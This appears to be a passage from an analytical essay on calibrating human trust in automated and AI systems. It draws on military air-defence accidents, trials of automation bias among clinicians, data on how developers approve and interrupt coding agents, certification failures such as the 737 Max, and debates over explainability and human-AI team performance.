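| | Army's Patriot | Navy's AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each contact, and can do so manually even in an automatic mode |
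| Training | Rote drills, with an emphasis on reacting quickly and trusting the system | Warnings that equipment may be faulty, with responsibility placed on the crew |
| Best-known disaster | Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003, killing three people | An Iranian airliner shot down in 1988, killing 290 people |
| What the system reported | Threats that did not exist | Correct data on a climbing civilian aircraft |

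The Navy's disaster involved the USS *Vincennes*, which was also fighting Iranian boats at the time. AEGIS had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation can encourage scepticism of a machine and still have a fatal accident, particularly under extreme stress.

The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two services and a few accidents. The Navy manual that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so its warnings may be a response to it. The manual also isn't especially cautious, since under it sailors are to assume that a contact is an enemy if it fails to identify itself correctly and time is short.

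The Army also had a reason to prefer automatic mode. Hawley accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to control each step. But he objects that the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other objects could confuse it. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. The Army therefore couldn't simply have adopted the Navy's habits, but it could have paid more attention to how the Patriot's mission differed from Safeguard's.

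### Was the software to blame?

Ding argues that explanations of accidents that focus on crews and their training miss earlier causes in how the software was developed. American military software has typically followed a waterfall model, in which developers fix the requirements first and then design, build and test the system in order. Operators mostly give feedback at the end, when changing the design is too expensive. They then have to work with confusing displays and known faults, and investigators blame them when an accident happens.

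Ding's account of the *Vincennes* casts doubt on the claim that AEGIS worked correctly. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, pushed unsuccessfully for the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Crews instead had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Ding also cites evidence that AEGIS may have given the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked for the altitude under the old number would then have seen an aircraft descending.

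On this account, the crew may not have distrusted AEGIS. The right information was in the system, but sailors in battle had little chance of noticing it. The Defense Department's 153-page report on the disaster refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

The Patriot also had known faults. Its difficulty telling friends from enemies had come up in training exercises, and a Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would have had very little time or information with which to overrule the system.

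Ding concedes that his theory explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well than the loss of the Tornado. Ghost tracks were hard to foresee, and he thinks the shootdown better fits the theory of normal accidents. According to that theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems with many parts that affect one another quickly, because some combinations of events will surprise everyone.

His wider evidence also has a gap. The three accidents he examines all involved software built with the waterfall model, but much other military software was built the same way, including systems with good safety records. His contrasting case is a program the Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked closely with users and could fix problems within hours. The program did well, but Ding acknowledges that this was a single operation lasting 17 days.

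Hawley's account supports both sides. He criticises the Pentagon for consulting users too late, and the Army for trusting the system naively and preparing its crews badly. In 1992 he had warned against relying on automatic mode, and the accidents vindicated him, which may bias his judgement. But his warning is also evidence that the general danger was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted this particular ghost track.

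### What the shootdown can prove

If the Patriot had correctly reported that no missile was coming, the operators' trust in it would have done no harm that day. A supporter of the engineering argument can therefore accept every detail of the story and conclude that the Army needed a better machine.

The false alarm would also have done no harm if the launchers had stayed on standby, or if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode and an operator had declined to fire. The accident required both the machine's error and the human arrangements that let it lead to a launch, so neither can be singled out as the cause of the pilot's death. It is more useful to ask which of the two the Army could have changed more easily and dependably, but one accident isn't enough evidence to tell.

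The *Vincennes* is a better test of CSET's claim that engineering is not sufficient, because the system's data were right and 290 people still died. But if Ding is right about the display, better engineering might have saved them too. In that case, the example supports CSET's claim only if the engineers' job is done once the system has the correct answer, even if the crew hasn't understood it.

Neither case shows how many of a machine's errors a better-prepared crew would catch. Hawley thinks deeper expertise is essential, while Ding thinks the Patriot's operators had almost no chance. To settle this, someone would have to give the same false tracks to crews with different training and count how often each held its fire.

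## Do training, checking routines and outside audits bring trust to the right level?

Training, checking routines and audits must produce appropriate reliance, the same standard that applies to explanations and confidence scores. A Patriot crew that fired at fewer false tracks would not necessarily be better, because it might also fire at fewer real missiles.

Suppose a course on the dangers of AI makes the selective soldier from the photograph example warier. The soldier now switches to the AI's answer in only 10 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, down from 15, but keeps the original answer in all 10 cases where only the soldier is right, up from 8. The total number of correct answers falls from 83 to 80. A trainer who tested the soldier only on those last 10 cases would see a perfect score and miss the overall decline.

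Advice on building trust often mixes two aims, raising trust and calibrating it. Irlenbusch separates them, arguing that governance should make reliance more warranted, not just more frequent. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Gaines and Mercier suggest judging a machine by its competence, character, caring and communication. These criteria could expose a bad machine, but Gaines and Mercier present trust itself as what a team needs. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, want operators to learn a system's limits so that they don't overrate it. They also expect that using AI early in training will give operators confidence, and that repetition will solidify it. The two aims are compatible when the machine is good, but repetition with a bad machine would solidify misplaced confidence.

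### What a course can teach

Some of the most direct recent evidence on training comes from a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported by Qazi and colleagues (2025) in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

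| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the errors did no damage in the other three cases, the loss in reasoning score on the affected ones was about 28 points.

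So 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor received it, and untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 40. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice, so some of the loss may have come from doctors missing out on help rather than being misled by errors. Separating the two would require a third group working without AI.

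An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did have a group without AI. In it, 58 doctors with AI training completed up to six cases each. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 per cent and the others 42.6 per cent, in about the same time per case. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. Those doctors would apparently have done better by copying its answers, although the scoring rewarded evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model tends to write out in full.

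After broadly similar training, doctors seem to have relied on AI too little in one trial and too much in the other. The courses may have taught them what language models are like in general but not how to recognise a particular wrong answer, which would explain both results. A doctor who knew the result of the first trial would have had good reason to accept most of the AI's advice in the second.

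Experience in the task itself may protect people more. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience made little difference when the suggestions were correct, with inexperienced radiologists rating 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3 per cent. When the suggestions were wrong, these figures fell to 19.8 and 45.5 per cent, so even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

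A smaller simulation with 20 trainee radiologists points the same way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees at the higher level of training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level. The cases were written descriptions instead of real images, and the researchers want a larger trial to confirm the result.

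This seems to conflict with the flight simulator experiment in the CSET report, where more experienced pilots detected fewer automation failures, possibly because the pilots had worked with reliable automation for years, whereas the radiologists had never used the fictitious product they were given. Most people gain experience both in their job and with the machines they use, and the first may help them catch a machine's errors while the second makes them more likely to miss them.

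Konaev and colleagues report evidence that training reduces complacency as people learn how reliable a system normally is, but also increases over-reliance as they grow familiar with the system and stop noticing risks. For example, a soldier who follows a driverless truck through 200 trouble-free drills learns that the truck is reliable, but also comes to think that watching it is wasted effort.

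Adding failures to the drills, as Schlicker and colleagues recommended, should help, but instructors have to be careful how many they add. If the truck fails once in ten drills but only once in 500 obstacles on the road, the soldier may trust it far too little. The instructor would need to tell the soldier how often it really fails and use the drills to teach what a failure looks like.

Christianson and colleagues also want to teach operators about their own habits. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. Christianson and colleagues say road safety research has repeatedly shown that people can correct such habits once they know about them. But a survey of software developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more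 likely than others to approve an AI agent's actions without close review. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but knowing about the danger evidently didn't stop them.

### Making people decide first

A checking routine applies to every decision, including those made long after a training course ends. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested interfaces that interrupt the habit of accepting whatever the AI suggests. One made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the most effective designs.

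A newer routine directs people's effort towards the answers that most need checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which again contained deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of verdicts from three language models from different families. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

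The benchmark figure could change only how much doctors relied on ChatGPT overall, whereas the traffic light could help them choose which answers to doubt. The trial tested the two together, so it can't show which one worked. Guo and colleagues found that people lose more by misjudging which answers to accept than by accepting too many, which suggests that it was the traffic light.

If so, the remedy for excessive trust in one model was to consult three more. That may be worthwhile, since models from different families should share fewer mistakes. But the doctor now has to trust the traffic light, which will show green if all three models make the same error as ChatGPT.

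### Asking permission for every step

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, often use a simpler routine in which they stop and ask the user before acting. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 97 per cent of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

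The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Low stakes don't easily explain why people did worse as the number of requests grew, although testers with long sessions may have differed from those with short ones. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check.

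The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts. Some users probably just want something different, but developers at least have an opinion on what a plan covers, and the agent asks them about it once instead of dozens of times.

Developers who check an AI agent's code carefully don't always check its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 203 developers described how they work with coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code wouldn't reveal it.

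Wu and colleagues surveyed volunteer developers, chosen for variety, who reported their own habits, so the exact percentage may not hold for developers in general. When they asked what would persuade the developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers involved being able to limit, observe or undo the agents' actions. Being able to undo an action reduces the harm from misplaced trust, but it doesn't make trust more accurate.

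Developers don't want more interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Yet their most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. If an agent checks in rarely enough to keep people's attention, more steps will go unseen, so somebody has to decide which steps people don't need to see.

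### What practice changes

Most people learn how far to trust an agent by using it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

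Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible and would be good news, but part of the rise in interruptions probably follows from switching off approval requests. Without requests to refuse, a person can stop the agent only by interrupting it.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing context or a correction. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had received enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their mind about the task. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply missing context or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns.

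The main gap is that these data don't record whether users interrupted at the right moments. Two developers could each oversee 1,000 turns, 90 of which go wrong. One could interrupt exactly those 90, while the other interrupts 90 turns at random and catches about eight of the bad ones. The data would show the same 9 per cent interruption rate for both.

Anthropic also reports that among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This drop could reflect calibrated trust, since people should intervene less as an agent improves, or growing complacency, if staff missed more of the errors that remained. Telling the two apart requires comparing the agent's errors with what people did about them.

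The developers in these figures may also differ in more than experience. Those who found the agent useless presumably stopped using it, so the group that reaches 750 sessions is partly selected for having trusted it from the start. Approval and interruption rates also measure only part of supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study, found that developers begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work, using improvised practices that keep changing.

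### Introducing a machine in stages

An organisation can also control its people's early experience of a new system by giving the system easy or low-risk work first. Christianson and colleagues recommend this for military AI and point to the Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, where Christianson was about to become vice commander. The wing eventually wants electronic warfare systems that adjust to an enemy in near real time. It plans to use machine learning first to speed up reprogramming aircraft software, which can take several years, so that engineers and operators get used to the technology before lives depend on it.

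DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved AI pilots from simulated dogfights to real aircraft, and its researchers recorded human pilots' bodily responses in flight as possible signs of how much they trusted the AI. Like a soldier's racing heart, these responses are ambiguous, because a pilot in a hard turn has other reasons to be tense.

Starting with easy work can also create too much trust. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row to make them trust a system, and a gradual introduction can have the same effect by accident. A convoy that spends six months on dry roads will enter its first dust storm when the soldiers are most confident in the truck. It would be better to include dust in the first stage, on a test track, where ten obstacles are enough to show if a truck handles it badly, and a mistake won't strand anyone.

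Christianson and colleagues also want organisations to monitor operators as well as the machine, as some carmakers do with cameras that check whether drivers are watching the road. An army that did this could notice that operators were paying less attention before an accident happened. However, a camera can show only that someone is looking, not what they would do if the truck swerved.

### Relying on someone else's verdict

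Sometimes an organisation decides for its people how far to rely on a machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots take off from American aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle during a catapult launch, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because correcting the angle manually makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

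A pilot who distrusts the computer still keeps their hands off, so the rule produces appropriate reliance whatever the pilot's attitude. Kahn thinks armed forces could govern AI well partly because they can control their users this way, through testing, doctrine and training. She also warns that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But such a rule depends on the quality of the tests behind it. If the Navy had misjudged the computer, every pilot who followed the rule would make the same mistake.

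Certification extends this arrangement to people outside the organisation. An auditor inspects the truck and issues a certificate, so the soldier only has to decide whether to believe the auditor instead of judging whether the truck brakes well in dust. That is usually easier, because one auditor can build up a record across hundreds of products.

A certificate's value depends on how many unsafe systems the auditor approves. Suppose 80 of 100 truck models are safe and 20 are not.

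| Auditor | Safe models certified | Unsafe models certified | Share of certified models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 2.6% |
| Lenient | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 11.6% |

Without any audit, 20 per cent of the models would be unsafe, so even the lenient auditor helps. But a truck certified by the lenient auditor is more than four times as likely to be unsafe as one certified by the strict auditor, and the two certificates may look identical on the dashboard.

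People can respond to such assurances whether or not they are true. The West Point cadets, for example, relied more on advisers that the researchers called well tested, although those advisers were no more accurate than the others.

A certificate can also go out of date. Konaev and colleagues warn against treating a system's trustworthiness as permanent, because its abilities depend on the setting and it may keep learning after it enters service. A certificate based on tests of last year's version on last year's roads may be weak evidence of how the truck a soldier uses today will perform.

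### Who checks the auditor?

The Boeing 737 Max shows what can happen when each party relies on the one before it. Christianson and colleagues recount that Boeing moved the engines of its standard 737 to save fuel, which changed how the aircraft flew. Selling it as a new aircraft would have required extensive pilot training, so Boeing added software that made it fly like the older model.

Boeing trusted the software because earlier flight-control software had been reliable, and pressed the Federal Aviation Administration to certify it. The agency trusted Boeing's own certification work. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led the software to push a Lion Air flight into repeated dives, and all 189 people on board died. A few months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing everyone on board.

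The software was not AI, but Boeing had made the kind of substitution this debate is about, relying on an engineering property instead of preparing the pilots. Pilots might never have needed the extra training if the software had worked, but when it failed, they had to deal with a system Boeing had designed so that they would not have to think about it.

The regulator, which was supposed to be an independent check, based its verdict largely on evidence from the company it was checking. Even that kind of check may be optional for AI developers. The White House accord of September 2026 includes an outside auditor, but it is voluntary. Companies can decline an audit they expect to fail, and may prefer a lenient auditor if they choose and pay for their own.

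Adding another auditor to inspect the first doesn't solve the problem, since somebody would then have to check the second. Solving it takes evidence that the auditor doesn't control. Crashes provide such evidence, but they kill people, and for rare failures they may take years to reveal a lenient auditor. A regulator could instead submit systems with planted faults and count how many the auditor found, much as Anthropic did with its testers and a dangerous command. Reviewers of the 737 Max accidents recommended giving experts on human behaviour a central part in certification. An audit along those lines would give a trained crew the faulty system and count how many faults the crew caught.

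## Is the engineering necessary, and can it ever be enough?

CSET claims that good engineering is "necessary, but not sufficient" for developing trust and calibrating it properly. These are different results, and the engineering may be necessary for one but not the other. CSET also assumes that the machine needs a crew, much as an auditor does when counting how many faults a crew catches, since nobody would worry about the crew's trust if the machine could do without them.

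### What people can do without

People don't need good engineering to trust a machine. They trusted chatbots that took their side in every quarrel, and trained doctors followed errors that researchers had planted in ChatGPT's advice. People don't need good engineering for calibrated trust either, which means trusting a machine only as much as its reliability warrants. Most people rightly don't trust a stopped clock, and the soldiers in Iraq who never used a robot that moved unexpectedly trusted it about as much as they should have.

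Good engineering is, almost by definition, necessary for trust that is both high and deserved, because trust is deserved only when a system's properties justify it. An army needs this kind of trust, since if everyone rightly distrusts a self-driving truck, a human driver stays on the dangerous road.

Patients and clinicians say they want evidence of this kind. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026) reports interviews about a system for ruling out a heart condition. Fourteen of 20 patients and 10 of 11 health professionals named validity as a condition for trusting its result. But eight of the patients said they would trust it as long as their doctor did, so they might never look at the evidence themselves.

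A system can deserve trust without having every property on CSET's list. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) doubt that lacking any single property makes a system untrustworthy in all settings. For example, a truck that never leaves a fenced depot doesn't have to withstand patterns an enemy paints on rocks. Reliability is the hardest property to do without, but a program that solves only half of all mazes can still be useful because people can check its paths instead of trusting it.

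### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Whether people need explanations is more controversial. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads the temperature from a good thermometer is justified in believing it, even if they don't know how thermometers work.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this theory to medical AI. If a system for calculating chemotherapy doses usually gets them right, they argue, hospital staff are justified in believing its next result even though nobody can follow the calculation. They take four kinds of evidence for a system's reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

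- Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data.
- They can test whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model.
- They can look at how well earlier systems and methods have worked in practice.
- Experts can judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem. A doctor who sees a coloured map of what influenced a diagnosis needs a reason to believe the map is accurate, and the software that drew it may be as hard to understand as the system it describes. This objection is weaker for explanations that people can check for themselves, such as a path through a maze.

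Medicine offers some support for relying on results, because persuasive explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that doctors also used aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it worked. But they point out that aspirin always works the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data.

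An algorithm's good record can also go out of date if the algorithm isn't updated when the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that learns to diagnose serious cancer when a scan is unclear and the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes, but the system keeps making the same diagnosis, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Because the patients do well afterwards, each needless operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials could expose the mistake. An explanation that mentioned the patient's address might also have prompted someone to ask about the factory.

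A system can also have an excellent record at the wrong task. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have discharged some of the patients in greatest danger. A reliabilist can fairly reply that the hospital should have tested the model on that decision, but the test itself could have harmed patients. If people can inspect the model, they may find the problem before such a test.

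Explanations are therefore not always necessary to justify believing an answer, but they can be an easy way to discover that a system's record no longer applies. They may matter more when there is no correct answer to compare with the system's. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. Its recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can see that judgement. Durán and Jongsma would have such a system rank several suitable treatments and have the doctor discuss their risks with the patient.

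Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They write that their theory doesn't require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a system is reliable, as Véliz and colleagues noticed. If the later sentence is right, a good record can't fully replace seeing how the system works. Alvarado (2024) likewise argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that the theory has trouble with the role of a system's internal features in its reliability.

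Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept that a good record can sometimes make up for a missing explanation, but they object to treating reliability as a property of the machine alone. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may feel certain there is a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. The same output leads to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in the other. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán (2025) now counts the setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm as part of the process that has to be reliable, but they think he hasn't worked out what follows from this.

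Schmidt and Blatt add that what counts as reliable depends on what is at stake. An accuracy of 95 per cent might be enough for finding doors but not for finding bombs. Most users can't examine a system's record themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want them to be able to rely on certification.

### When the operator's judgement adds nothing

An engineer could make the bolder claim that engineering replaces trust instead of producing the right level of it, because the operator's trust stops mattering once the system is good enough. For example, pilots who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch are safe whether or not they trust the flight computer.

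The example of the photographs of objects on a road shows how this could happen. The AI originally judged 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and the selective soldier did better by choosing when to overrule it. Suppose engineers improve the AI until it gets 90 right. The soldier still gets 70 right alone, switches to the AI's answer in 75 per cent of the cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 80 per cent of the cases where only they are right.

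| Photographs out of 100 | Original AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 66 |
| Only the soldier right | 10 | 4 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 24 |
| Neither right | 10 | 6 |
| Score of always following the AI | 80 | 90 |
| Score of the selective soldier | 83 | 87 |
| Score of perfect selection | 90 | 94 |

The soldier is exactly as good at choosing as before, but now does worse than someone who follows the AI without thinking.

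The soldier no longer meets Schemmer and colleagues' condition for beating the AI:

relative self-reliance × cases only the person gets right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases only the AI gets right

With the original AI, the soldier gained 8 cases and lost 5. With the improved one, the soldier gains 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and loses 0.25 × 24 = 6. Even a soldier who kept every right answer would gain only 4 cases and still lose 6. To break even while keeping 80 per cent of their right answers, the soldier would have to switch to the AI's answer in about 21 of the 24 cases where only the AI is right, instead of 18.

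The exact point at which selection stops helping depends on how much the soldier's mistakes overlap with the AI's. If their mistakes were independent, this soldier would beat the AI only while the AI was right less than about 88 per cent of the time. People may not notice when a system passes that point. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods.

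### People and AI against the better of the two

Experiments suggest that many teams have already passed it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and together.

| Comparison | Average difference (standard deviations) |
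|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the results would have been better still if the better of the two had done the whole task alone. This may be why some reviews are more positive. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 narrative review, concludes that clinicians with AI often do better than either alone. It covers only medicine and doesn't average results as Vaccaro and colleagues do.

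Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

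Plain reluctance to change one's mind could produce a similar pattern. A stubborn soldier might switch in only half of the cases where only the AI is right, but keep 95 per cent of their own right answers. With the improved AI, this soldier would score about 82, well below the AI's 90. If the soldier got 90 right alone and the AI 70, the same habits would give a score of about 91, slightly better than the soldier alone. The soldier is no better at judging when to switch in the second case, but stubbornness loses fewer right answers because there are fewer cases where only the AI is right.

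The type of task made a significant difference to how well the human-AI combinations did, but explanations and confidence scores did not. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, though there were too few of these results to rule out no gain.

These averages are limited evidence for removing the operator. Results varied enormously between experiments. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the averages provide little evidence about other ways of sharing the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was very uncertain. Vaccaro and colleagues also used the results to identify whether the person or the AI was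 better, whereas an army has to work that out before it can remove either one.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. They think the experiments understate how well people can perform. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave people this feedback.

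When people received explanations without such feedback, combinations performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When they received both, combinations performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways.

If feedback does cause the improvement, that supports CSET, because people would need a chance to learn as well as a good system. But they may learn to defer. In three experiments with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. A soldier who learns to follow the improved AI every time will raise their score from 87 to 90 but will no longer contribute any judgement of their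 own. To score above 90, the soldier must learn to recognise the four cases in which only they are right.

### What a score of 90 leaves out

Someone still has to decide to use the AI. A commander who orders every soldier to follow it must believe that it is right 90 per cent of the time and will be as accurate on the next road. The engineer can reply that this is an easier judgement than the soldier's, because the commander can study test results at a desk and needs to know only how good the AI is overall. Under Peng and colleagues' theorem, a team can also follow the same member every time without risking a worse result than its least accurate member would get alone. But if the commander is wrong about the AI, every convoy will make the same mistakes.

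A score of 90 also counts all mistakes equally. In 100 photographs, the selective soldier corrects about three of the improved AI's mistakes and adds six new ones. That is still worthwhile if the corrected mistakes are, on average, more than about twice as harmful as the added ones. If the AI had mistaken mines for debris, and the soldier's mistakes were unnecessary stops for debris, a convoy would be much safer with the soldier's 87 than with the AI's 90.

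The engineer could respond by making the AI more cautious, so that it stops whenever there is even a small chance of a mine. This would prevent mistakes about objects the AI classifies with low confidence, but not about a well-disguised mine that it classifies as debris with high confidence. The soldier is useful only if they can recognise some of those mines, and a test could establish in advance whether they can.

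Even a perfectly accurate prediction may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects whether a premature baby is at risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. If the risk is 20 per cent, treating immediately is better only if waiting for symptoms would harm an infected baby more than four times as much as unnecessary antibiotics would harm an uninfected one. The algorithm can estimate the risk, but people have to judge how bad each harm would be. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that a justified belief in the result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it, and they want people to stay involved in the decision.

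They also argue that doctors can be responsible for using a system they don't fully understand, as they already are with MRI scanners. But the law has not fully settled who is responsible when an AI-supported diagnosis contributes to a patient's harm, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a 2026 review.

Responsibility is a weaker argument for letting operators overrule a system case by case. An army can hold a commander responsible for adopting the AI, and a manufacturer responsible for what it told the commander. If a soldier's corrections make the results worse on balance, keeping the soldier there only to take the blame is unfair to the soldier and dangerous for the convoy.

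### Is trust the right aim?

If a machine can sometimes do its job even if its operator doesn't trust it, perhaps engineers shouldn't try to produce trust at all. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be trustworthiness rather than more trust, because trusting someone who doesn't deserve it does harm. But she also wants people to have the evidence to judge who deserves their trust. An engineer who builds an excellent truck but doesn't share the test results would meet only part of her demand.

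Philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, their term for calibrated trust, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, point out that a person can have one without the other. Someone who reads convincing but forged test reports has justified trust in a bad system, and someone who trusts a good system on a lucky guess has well-grounded trust without justification. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, which reports the views of an expert panel in 2025, recommends promoting trust only when it is justified, well grounded and plausible, where "plausible" means that the conditions for trust are present.

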